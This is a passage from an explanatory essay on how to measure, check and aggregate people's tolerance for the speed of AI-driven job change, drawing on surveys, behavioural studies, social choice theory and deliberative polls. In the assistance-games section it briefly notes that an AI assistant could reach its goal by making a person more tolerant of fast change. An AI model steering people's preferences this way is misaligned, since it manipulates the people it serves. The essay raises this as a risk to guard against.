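Suppose a claims handler turns down £34,000 a year in a job that AI may soon take over and accepts £31,000 in a secure one. Security is worth either £1,000 or £5,000 a year to her, and the system starts by treating the two values as equally likely. Under the logit model, with utility in thousands of pounds, she had an 88% chance of taking the secure job if security is worth £5,000 and a 12% chance if it is worth £1,000. Her choice raises the probability of the higher value from 50% to 88%. But if the secure job also has a shorter commute, worth £3,000 a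 year to her, she would probably have taken it either way. The probability should then rise only to 58%, but a system without data on the commute would still calculate 88%.

Other behaviour is even harder to interpret. Someone who adopts an AI tool may like it or may be following orders. Retraining suggests that a person expects change, but it doesn't show that they want it slower. People who can't afford a course may mind a fast transition more than those who take one. A vote for a candidate covers dozens of issues. To infer what people want from what they do, a system also has to know what they believe and which options they had.

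A system can also act before it has finished learning. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant work towards the same goal, but only the human knows what it is. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both know at the start how probable each goal is, and the assistant updates these probabilities after each human action. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

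Because the assistant succeeds only if the human does, its uncertainty gives it a reason to check before acting. After the two questions above, there is a 9% chance that a 10-year plan is too fast for the claims handler. If imposing it on her wrongly would do 20 units of harm, and finding out for certain would cost 1 unit in delay, going straight ahead has an expected cost of about 1.8. The assistant should find out first. (It could also succeed by making her more tolerant of speed, so whoever encodes her preference has to guard against that.)

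Earlier assistance games mostly had very few possible goals, but *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who interact many times, with the assistant seeing only the human's actions. With enough rounds, their algorithms come close to at least 63% of the value of the best joint plan, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall from that 63% takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. An insurer that automates many small tasks in sequence may provide enough rounds for an assistant to learn from, but a country goes through the whole transition only once.

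### Why adoption misleads

Two freelance translators compete for the same clients, and each can adopt AI now or gradually. Each cell in the invented table below shows the first translator's payoff, then the second's. Higher is better.

| | Second adopts now | Second adopts gradually |
|---|---|---|
| First adopts now | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| First adopts gradually | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If only one adopts now, that one takes most of the other's clients. If both do, neither gains clients, prices fall, and both spend their weekends learning new tools. Each is better off adopting now whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other adopts gradually and 2 instead of 1 if the other adopts now. So both adopt now and get 2, though each would have preferred that both adopt gradually and get 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and competing firms can face a similar one over automation.

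A system that watched the translators would see two people rushing to adopt AI and might conclude that they like fast change. More observations of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. If the payoff when both adopt now were 5 each instead of 2, they would behave the same way, but they would both want fast adoption. To tell the two cases apart, the system needs to know how each would feel if the other adopted more slowly.

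Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found something similar in social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) used experiments with real incentives to measure how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which assumes that everyone else keeps using the platform, both made students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use a platform when others do, both made students worse off, and many active users preferred that the platforms not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes people as feeling compelled to use social media. These findings confirm that people can use a product heavily while wishing everyone used it less, though they are evidence about whether a product should exist, not how quickly it should spread.

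AI may create such a trap by degrading its own training data. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a model in which each person gains by delegating work to AI, but later AI systems then train on more AI-written material and get worse. Everyone in the model eventually loses, though no one's choice was bad for them at the time.

People's words and behaviour can also differ because one person's purchase changes very little. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), 654 people began reading a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. They rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. The same was true of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Some of them may not have meant it. Others may have wanted to know how the story ended while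 still wishing that people wrote more of the stories they read.

An interviewer could fix this by asking about the two situations separately: how soon the translators would adopt AI if their competitors did so this year, and how soon they would like everyone to adopt it. Better still, a translators' association could hold a binding ballot on a common timetable, because translators could then vote for a slower pace without having to fall behind alone.

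### Simulated respondents

A language model can also answer survey questions as if it were a particular person, which is much cheaper than asking the person. Models given only someone's demographics do this badly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on an American survey and one covering 63 countries. None predicted individual answers better than the best simple statistical method, and on the international survey they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Their answers were also stereotyped. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models didn't fix this. A simulated poll on the pace of change would probably also exaggerate the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

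Giving a model more information about a person improves its predictions, but not enough to make them reliable. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models Dutch people's earlier survey answers and tested them on later ones. On questions from the panel's regular surveys, the best version matched about 54% of answers exactly, compared with 48% with no information about the person. It did worst on subjective questions, questions that divided people, and people with unusual answers. A survey about pace is likely to involve all three, and a fifth of its respondents might refuse any trade.

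Park and colleagues' simulated respondents, even with interviews and survey answers to work from, reacted to experimental treatments about five times as strongly as real people did. In the economic games, their choices were closer to those that earn the most money than real people's were. If they did the same when trading income against time, they would take the money too readily and make slower change look less valuable than it is. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) finds that statistical models fitted to simulated respondents predict real people's scores worse than using the average does.

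Polling organisations are also sceptical of simulated respondents. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on polling and AI treats asking real people about their views as a core principle of polling. Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to human respondents, tested simulations against 996 Americans and concluded that they are suitable for exploration but not measurement (Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*). Prolific has an interest in that conclusion, but academic results support it too.

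Simulating people's answers can't replace asking them about a change that nobody has lived through. All these tests compared simulated answers with real ones, and there are no answers from people who have experienced a 5-year AI transition. Real respondents also have to imagine that transition, and may get it wrong. But researchers can ask them again once it has started, and those who mainly want a say get one by answering.

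Simulation is more useful for testing the questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions for 22 new questions, published before anyone in the Baltimore area had answered them. The simulations ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The predicted answers could still be far off. For example, the simulations predicted that 64% of people had opened their windows in the past day, when the real figure was 37.5%. A designer could use this method to spot a wording that nearly everyone would answer with "slower". The simulations were much less reliable at predicting which questions would get the most varied answers.

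## Checking answers for forecasting errors and status quo bias

Suppose a claims handler has said, honestly and more than once, that the shortest transition she would accept is 10 years. She could still be wrong. Her answer depends on how much she expects AI to change in that time and on how she expects to feel about it, and people misjudge both. She may also just prefer what she is used to. We can't check her answer directly against her true tolerance, but each kind of mistake has a test that can reveal it.

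### Mistakes about AI

People who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of US adults and Anthropic staff, and found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. On average, employed Americans put the share of their work AI could do at 28% of their working hours, and the staff put it at 75%, according to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree about how capable AI will be rather than about the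 effect capable AI would have on jobs.

Anthropic's staff aren't necessarily right. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees therefore have early experience of what AI can do, but in a very unusual workplace.

People who expected fast AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts than those who expected slow progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took between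 six and 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, found by AI agents.

These were mostly mistakes about how fast AI capabilities would advance. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Someone whose forecast for mathematics was off by decades may therefore have had a fairly accurate idea of how fast offices were changing. Surveys should check people's beliefs about how fast AI is advancing separately from their beliefs about how fast it is changing society.

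People can also be wrong about what AI has already done. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3% had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, and 6% had got a job that AI created. The poll misses people who lost a job and are still out of work, so 3% is probably too low. Even so, a respondent who objects to the pace of change because they think AI has already taken a fifth of the jobs in town is objecting to a faster pace than the actual one.

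### The same tolerance, a different answer

A person says "too fast" when the speed they expect, e, is greater than the fastest speed they would tolerate, T:

e > T

A person's answer to whether AI is moving too fast shows whether they expect a faster pace than they would tolerate, but not what either pace is. Suppose AI does none of two people's work in 2026, and both would tolerate it taking over an extra 10% of their working hours each year. One expects it to take over 28% by 2030, or 7 points a year, and says the pace is fine. The other expects 75%, or about 19 points a year, and says it is too fast. A poll would record a disagreement even though both would tolerate the same pace.

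One person's answer can change in the same way. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* notes that the share of Americans expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August to 44% in late September, possibly because of the mathematical news in between. When the share saying "too fast" rises, people may have become less tolerant of rapid change, or they may expect AI to be more capable.

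To keep forecasting errors out of the answers, a survey can state the speed of change and then ask whether people would accept it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes three versions of the US economy in 2030 that a survey could adapt. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the share of tasks AI would do in each version.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks done by AI | GDP, compared with no AI | Jobs and pay |
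|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Little effect on unemployment |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | Unemployment of 4.6%, flat pay for knowledge workers |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32.4% | Unemployment above typical recession levels, pay for knowledge workers down more than 10% |

Someone who accepts the substantial scenario but not the extreme one has a limit between 12% and a third of tasks by 2030, whichever one they expect. Anthropic calculates that the typical American's expectations match the substantial scenario, while about one person in ten expects the extreme one. An ordinary poll therefore mostly measures how people feel about the substantial scenario and gives little evidence of what they would want if the extreme one arrived.

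Respondents should also say how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose a woman objects only to the extreme scenario and gives it a 10% chance. She has little reason to want AI slowed today. If she reads the staff's forecasts and raises the chance to 50%, she may urgently want it slowed, even though her tolerance for change is the same. If researchers record her tolerance and her forecast separately, they can update the forecast later without interviewing her again.

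These scenarios have a flaw for measuring pacing preferences, since they differ in how far the change has gone by 2030 as well as how fast it went. A better version would have AI eventually do a third of the economy's work in every scenario, with the same final pay and employment, and vary only whether it reaches that share by 2030, 2036 or 2046.

AI systems could help write such scenarios. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they are as good at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. "What would happen to jobs if adoption took ten years?" is a conditional question, so respondents should see a range of answers to it rather than a single forecast.

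### Mistakes about oneself

Affective forecasting means predicting one's own feelings. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure, a permanent post. They also asked people who had already been granted or denied it how happy they were.

| Happiness, from 1 to 7, in the first five years | Got tenure | Denied tenure |
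|---|---|---|
| Predicted by people still waiting | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Reported by people who knew the result | 5.2 | 4.7 |

People waiting for the decision expected it to make a difference of 2.5 points, but the difference among those who knew the result was 0.5. Gilbert and colleagues argue that people are good at making the best of bad news but don't foresee that they will.

If the claims handler makes the same mistake, she will ask for a slower transition than she needs. But the professors also overestimated how happy good news would make them, and she may overestimate how much happier a higher income would make her. When she trades income against time, the two errors partly cancel out. The professors' error about bad news was nearly twice as large, so people like them would still lean towards too much caution.

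The groups were small, and the predictions and later reports came from different people. Levine, Lench and colleagues made a more serious criticism in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). Someone who has just read about being denied tenure and is then asked how happy they would be "in general" may answer how happy they would be about the denial. People asked years later answer about their lives in general, so the two numbers would measure different things, and some of the gap would come from the wording. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that the error also appears in studies without this problem. The wording probably explains part of the gap in some studies, but not the whole finding.

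Job loss may be an exception. An academic who is denied tenure usually finds other work, whereas people who stay unemployed recover much less, as the German studies of life satisfaction found. A claims handler who expects long unemployment to hurt for years could therefore be right, but could still overestimate the harm. Odermatt and Stutzer, in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2019), compared Germans' predictions of their life satisfaction in five years with what they reported five years later. People who had become unemployed or been widowed made systematic errors, partly because they hadn't foreseen how they would adapt. The unemployed people were already out of work when they made their predictions, so the study is weak evidence of how well someone with a secure job can imagine losing it.

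Before the department closes, the insurer could ask its staff there to predict how satisfied with life they will be after six months and after two years, then ask them at those times how satisfied they are, using the same wording. The results would come too late for this department but would help the next one.

A simpler exercise might reduce the error beforehand. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, in *Focalism* (2000), had some students think about what else they would be doing in the days after a football match. These students predicted that the result would affect their mood less than other students did. A survey could similarly ask people to describe an ordinary week two years after losing their job, including things like the school run and the bills, before they say how they would feel. The survey should not suggest what the week contains, because a person without work may have little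 to do.

### Testing for status quo bias

Californian electricity customers show how strongly people can favour what they have. Some had a reliable supply and others a cheaper, less reliable one, and researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% chose the combination they already had, and 5.7% chose the one the other group had. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% kept theirs and 5.8% wanted the better supply. The study appears in Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, which proposes a way of detecting this bias. Applied to the speed of change, the argument goes like this:

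1. The speed of change can take many different values.
2. Only a few of these are local optima, where a small step in either direction makes things worse.
3. Without some special reason, today's speed is therefore unlikely to be one of them.
4. Anyone who thinks that both slightly faster and slightly slower change would be worse is claiming that today's speed is a local optimum.
5. That person should explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

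The conclusion is only a suspicion, since a person can have a good reason and be bad at putting it into words.

To apply the test, researchers should ask people who want future change to be slower whether today's pace is already too fast. The 64% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly have already said yes. They want a different pace from today's, so the test doesn't suggest status quo bias in their answers. It gives more reason to suspect bias among the 27% who said the pace was about right. But "about right" covers a wide range, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is weaker for big changes than for small ones. It would be fairer to ask this group about a pace one tenth faster and one tenth slower.

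Someone who passes this test can still be biased towards the status quo, because slower change also means keeping today's jobs for longer. It can help to ask about a past change, such as whether online banking should have taken twice as long to replace bank branches. A person who is glad that every earlier change happened as fast as it did, but wants change from AI slowed, needs to explain what is different about AI. They may have a good answer, for example that AI affects many more occupations at once.

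### Good reasons to prefer the present pace

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can defend the status quo without being biased. For example, switching the United States to metric units might cost more than it is worth, even if metric units are better. For the case they care about, making people more intelligent, they reply that the transition costs come once while the benefits are permanent.

That reply is much weaker when the question is about pace. A slower transition still ends in the same place, so society loses only some years of the permanent benefits. Going too fast and waiting can both cause temporary losses, and either loss could be larger. Someone who wants slower change because retraining places are limited is making an ordinary claim about adjustment costs, which researchers can check.

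Reliance on existing conditions, like that of the insurer's 57-year-old employee with his mortgage, is also a good reason to object. If reliance explains the objections, long-serving staff should object much more than new recruits. If the recruits object just as strongly, something else explains the objections, perhaps bias or attachment to the job. Attachment isn't an error either. Bostrom and Ord note that people who refuse to swap a mug they have just been given may have grown fond of it, and they count people's emotional reactions among the real effects of a change.

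Bostrom and Ord propose a double reversal test for cases where transition costs make an answer hard to interpret. It also works for questions about pace. Imagine that a cheap foreign AI system speeds up job losses, and the government caps yearly layoffs to keep change at today's pace. Later the foreign system disappears. If the cap stays, change will become slower than today. Should the government lift it? Now imagine that a chip shortage slows change, and the government subsidises AI adoption to keep up today's pace. When the shortage ends, keeping the subsidy would make change faster than today. Should the government end it?

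| The cap | The subsidy | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | End | Prefers a slower pace than today's |
| Lift | Keep | Prefers a faster pace than today's |
| Lift | End | Prefers today's pace |
| Keep | Keep | Prefers whatever policy is already in place |

People who would keep both policies want change to be slower than today in one case and faster in the other. This is hard to explain except by bias or a belief that repealing a policy does harm in itself. People who would remove both may have good reasons to prefer today's pace. Similarly, Bostrom and Ord would oppose both raising and lowering average height, because clothes and buildings are made for people of current heights.

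### Should the view before or after the change count?

Suppose the department closes in one year, against the claims handler's wishes, and three years later she says it was fine. This doesn't prove that her first answer was wrong, though that conclusion would be convenient for her employer. She may have adjusted her wants to fit what she could get. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences.

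Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, gives a real example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen concluded that the widows had learned to expect less, not that they were healthier.

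In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in India for decades. Only men could move up to better-paid work, and she accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction alone can't show that an arrangement is just, and proposes a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be. The list protects people who have stopped complaining, but someone other than those people has to write it.

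Approval after a fast transition can mislead in more ordinary ways too. The people who did worst may have moved away or stopped answering surveys. Those who remain have lived through only one speed, so they can't compare it with another. They may also be judging the outcome instead of the speed. A former claims handler who loves nursing can be glad she changed jobs and still think it was cruel to give her only one year to do it. And if later approval were enough, a government could justify any speed that people eventually got used to.

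The claims handler's first answer may also be an adaptive preference, since she had never been a nurse when she gave it and might have been resigned to a job that bored her. Her first answer therefore doesn't automatically take priority over her later one.

Elster suggests checking whether people were free to have the alternative. If they were and still prefer what they have, necessity can't have produced the preference. The insurer could let staff choose between leaving after one year and leaving after three. If those who left early still approve two years later, their approval is better evidence than approval from people who had no choice. It is still imperfect evidence, because people who choose to leave early probably had better prospects to begin with.

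### Reporting every answer

A researcher can combine these checks in one study. Everyone first answers the plain question about the shortest acceptable transition. A random half of the sample then reads about the scenarios, the record of past forecasts, and what displaced workers tend to lose, and everyone answers again two months later. The half who read nothing show how much answers change without the reading. Information may not make people less worried. In the British experiment, those who tried generative AI felt no more at risk than the others, but Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the Claude users whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about losing their jobs.

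Next, researchers tell half of the respondents that the existing plan takes 5 years and the other half that it takes 20, then measure how much the answers shift with the stated plan.

Finally, they ask people who have been through something similar, such as claims staff at an insurer that has already automated. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), found that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the man than from his profile and photograph. Losing a career is very different from a five-minute date, but the result is a reason to show respondents what former claims staff said. The researchers should look for former staff who never found another job as well as those who did, and for young people who started work after the change.

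The results might look like these invented ones.

| Who answered, and how | Typical shortest acceptable transition |
|---|---|
| Current staff, first answer | 15 years |
| Current staff, two months later, no information | 14 years |
| Current staff, two months later, after information | 11 years |
| Current staff, told that the existing plan is 5 years | 8 years |
| Current staff, told that the existing plan is 20 years | 16 years |
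| Displaced staff at another insurer | 12 years |
| People who started work there afterwards | 4 years |

Reducing these answers to one corrected figure assumes that we know which answer is the mistake. The 8-year gap between the two groups who heard about an existing plan shows that many people have no firm number in mind, but not whether 8 or 16 years is closer to what they want. A firm in a hurry could also choose whichever correction gave the smallest number. If the researchers publish the whole table, everyone can see that a 3-year plan is faster than any group would typically accept and that a 20-year plan is slower than any group needs. For anything in between, the managers have to say whose answer they are relying on, and why.

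## Combining the tolerances of people who disagree

People would still disagree about speed even if their answers had no errors. The insurer can give each employee a different leaving date, but a country has one tax code and one national job market, so in many matters everyone has to live with the same speed.

Suppose a country consists of five equally sized groups whose ideal transition lengths are 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 years. The median, or middle answer, is 10 years, and the mean is 15.6 years.

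A pollster could instead have asked what share of the change should happen each year. The same groups would then answer 33.3%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The mean of these speeds is about 14.2% a year, which would complete the change in about 7.1 years. That is less than half the average when the groups answer in years, even though their preferences are the same. The median speed is 10% a year, which still gives 10 years.

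A mean gives the most influence to the group whose number is furthest from the rest, which is the slowest group (40) when researchers average years and the fastest group (33.3%) when they average speeds. Researchers who report a mean are therefore choosing whose wishes count for more, perhaps without noticing. To defend the choice, they would have to show that their unit tracks how much people mind. For example, if each doubling of the length matters equally, as the logarithmic formula for the choice experiment assumes, they should average the logarithms, which gives about 10.4 years.

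### Why exaggerating doesn't move the median

Preferences about length are single-peaked if each person has one ideal length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median ideal length then beats every alternative in a majority vote. For example, the groups that want 3, 5 and 10 years all choose 10 over 20, and the groups that want 10, 20 and 40 years all choose 10 over 5.

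The median also gives people no reason to lie. If the 40-year group claims to want 162 years, the mean rises to exactly the 40 years it really wants, but the median stays at 10. That group could move the median only by naming a number below 10, which would make the transition even shorter. Averaging speeds gives the 3-year group a reason to lie, because it can get its 3 years by claiming to want the whole change done in about nine months.

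In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules ensure that nobody gains by exaggerating. If preferences are single-peaked, the rules that do this and treat everyone alike are essentially medians, sometimes with a few fixed votes added. A country that fears going too fast more than going too slowly could add two fixed votes for 40 years, each counting as much as one group's vote. The median of the seven votes is then 20 years, and exaggerating still gains nobody anything.

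The reasoning so far assumes that each number is the transition length a person would most like. The claims handler's 10 years was instead the shortest transition she would accept. If the five groups' numbers were limits too, two-fifths of the country would find a 10-year transition intolerable, and we have no theorem for deciding whether that is too many. Some people's preferences also have two peaks. A worker aged 50 might like a 3-year transition, because she could start again at 53, or a 40-year one, because she would retire first, but dread a 10-year one, because she would lose her job at 60.

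### Compensation breaks the majority

Black's result applies to one question at a time. Suppose three equal groups now vote on plans that combine a length with a level of tax-funded compensation for displaced workers.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with secure jobs | 10 years, no compensation | 20 years, modest | 5 years, generous |
| Young jobseekers | 5 years, generous | 10 years, no compensation | 20 years, modest |
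| Older workers in threatened jobs | 20 years, modest | 5 years, generous | 10 years, no compensation |

The secure workers mostly want low taxes, the jobseekers want the new economy soon, and the older workers want time or, failing that, money. By two to one, voters prefer the 5-year plan to the 10-year plan, the 10-year plan to the 20-year plan, and the 20-year plan to the 5-year plan, so every plan loses to another. The chair can therefore make any plan win by holding two votes and saving that plan for the second. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when policies differ along two or more dimensions, someone who controls the order of votes can generally lead a majority to almost any outcome.

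A parliament could settle compensation first and then vote on the length of the transition. The median preference would again decide the length, but people who would accept 5 years with generous compensation may want 20 without it, so the order of the votes still affects the result. A ballot on speed should at least state what displaced workers would get.

### Giving some people more weight

The median gives the same weight to a person who will lose a career as to one who will hardly notice the change. If the 20- and 40-year groups hold the threatened jobs and their votes count double, the median rises from 10 years to 20. The argument for giving them more weight is that they bear the losses, which can last for decades, and that others judge their interests badly. In Dong's study, people who didn't claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI.

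But officials would have to decide who is exposed, and every profession would have a reason to say it was exposed. A patient waiting for a treatment also has a lot at stake and may want the opposite. Extra votes make most sense when a decision mainly affects a known group, as in a ballot of the insurer's own staff.

Quadratic voting, an idea of the economist Glen Weyl, lets people show how strongly they feel. Everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across many issues, and casting n votes on one issue takes n² credits. With 100 credits, a person can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 on each of four issues. The second vote takes 3 more credits, the third 5 more and the fourth 7 more, so someone who cares twice as much about an issue will cast roughly twice as many votes on it.

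Suppose the choice is between a 10-year plan and a 20-year plan. Members of the three groups that prefer 10 years care mildly and cast 2 votes each, while members of the other two care strongly and cast 5 each. For every five people, one from each group, the 20-year plan gets 10 votes and the 10-year plan gets 6. The minority wins, but its members give up influence on other issues by casting more votes on this one. That trade-off is an advantage over ordinary surveys, where people can report strong feelings without giving anything up.

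Quadratic voting rewards organisation. One person spends 25 credits to cast five votes, but five people who cast one vote each spend only 5 between them, so someone who creates fake accounts or an employer who pressures staff can get the same votes for fewer credits. Credits also show only how much someone cares about pace compared with the other issues on the ballot. A woman worried about a sick child, a bad landlord and a threatened job has to split her credits among them, while a man whose only worry is AI can spend all of his on it.

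Others would give priority to the worst off. One version chooses the length that minimizes the disappointment of the most disappointed group. If disappointment is measured in years, that length is 21.5 years, halfway between 3 and 40. If it is measured in speeds, the length is about 5.6 years, so the unit matters even more than it does for the mean. Only the two extreme groups' answers affect the result, and both groups gain by exaggerating.

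It is more sensible to find out who has the lowest income and the fewest prospects, and then ask them what they want. They may not want slower change. A cleaner who can't afford a lawyer might gain from cheap AI legal advice, while the lawyer, who is much better off, asks for the change to take 40 years.

### Whose answers go in

The choice of whom to ask can matter more than the rule. Suppose the country also counts patients waiting for treatments that AI might help find, and people in poorer countries who hope for cheap medical advice and tutoring. If each of these two groups is as large as one of the original five and wants 3 years, the median falls from 10 years to 5.

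We can't assume that people in poorer countries want AI to change society quickly. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, contrasts a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution with a "development-first" outlook that is more common in Africa and India. Consistent with this, Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety over innovation in India. But an Indian call-centre worker could lose their job to a system that a British bank adopts, and has no vote on how fast the bank adopts it. International surveys are still too limited to settle the question. In one survey round, the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public input into AI, questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries, or about 16 per country, and it warns that the survey isn't nationally representative.

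Future workers can't answer a survey. They will live with the result longest and experience the least of the transition, so they might favour speed. The girls who grew up after the telephone exchanges switched to dial did well, but today's young jobseekers may be doing worse than people already in work, so nobody can speak for the next generation with much confidence. Including teenagers in the sample helps a little.

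### Letting people discuss it first

Most people answer a poll on AI without having thought much about it. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers first survey a random sample of people. The participants then read balanced material, discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, before answering the same questions again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, lasts longer and writes its own proposals.

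Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days in a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. In their preamble, published in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". Yet none of their 20 proposals would slow AI down. They asked politicians to act without delay. To help workers, they proposed a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, money for retraining, and changes to unemployment insurance.

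On average, members said they viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. They could evidently like the technology more and still worry about its speed, so greater optimism doesn't show that people will tolerate a faster transition. The assembly was also less representative than a random draw suggests. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered the questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend. Those 177 were more often university-educated than the other respondents, an imbalance the organisers partly corrected when they drew the final 40.

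Other exercises came closer to the question of pace without putting it to participants. In a deliberative poll of 503 Americans and Indians, also in November 2025, participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about their use in medicine and finance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. For these people, the right time to adopt AI depended on whether such safeguards were in place rather than on a date.

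*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a discussion on vTaiwan, an online consultation project in Taiwan, about whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Only 30% of participants changed their opinion, and the group remained almost as divided as possible, at 0.95 on the project's polarisation index. The index ended at 0.75 for another statement about AI. Discussion may therefore be less effective at settling how far governments should steer the economy than at settling narrower questions.

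In 2026, California invited all its residents to comment on AI and planned to pick small discussion groups by lottery from the volunteers (ODI, *California wants to hear from you on AI*). The ideas with the most support were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026).

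No deliberative exercise appears to have asked the same people, before and after deliberating, how many years the transition should take, so we don't know whether discussion would move the median. An exercise that did ask should include a control group, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* did. That October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law compared 202 Americans who deliberated with 273 who didn't. Without a control group, a shift caused by a dramatic month of AI news could be mistaken for an effect of the discussion.

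AI can also run the discussion. In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, people write down their opinions, one language model drafts group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. The group criticises the best draft, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups ended up less divided and that, after the criticism, the system gave minority views more than their share of weight.

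A system that searches for agreement could easily do badly on pace. All five groups might endorse "change should be gradual and fair", even if one means 3 years and another means 40. The mediator should have to put a number in every draft, and the organisers should publish how many people still want a different number.

People's distrust of AI could also skew who takes part in an assembly. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion that AI would run, and their attitudes to AI affected how they reacted. An AI-run assembly on the speed of AI might therefore lose the people who want the slowest change. Simulated participants wouldn't replace them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated a real South Korean deliberation on nuclear reactors, and the simulated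 citizens matched neither the panel's opening opinions nor how those opinions changed.

Even a well-run assembly shows a government what the public would think after four days of study, which most voters won't have done. If 40 people settle on 15 years and the country still wants 10, the government has to explain why it is following the assembly. Assemblies are also slow, so *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening them in advance to set bounds within which officials can act quickly in an emergency. An assembly on the pace of change might set a range of 10 to 20 years and let officials adjust the speed within it.

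### What parliaments propose

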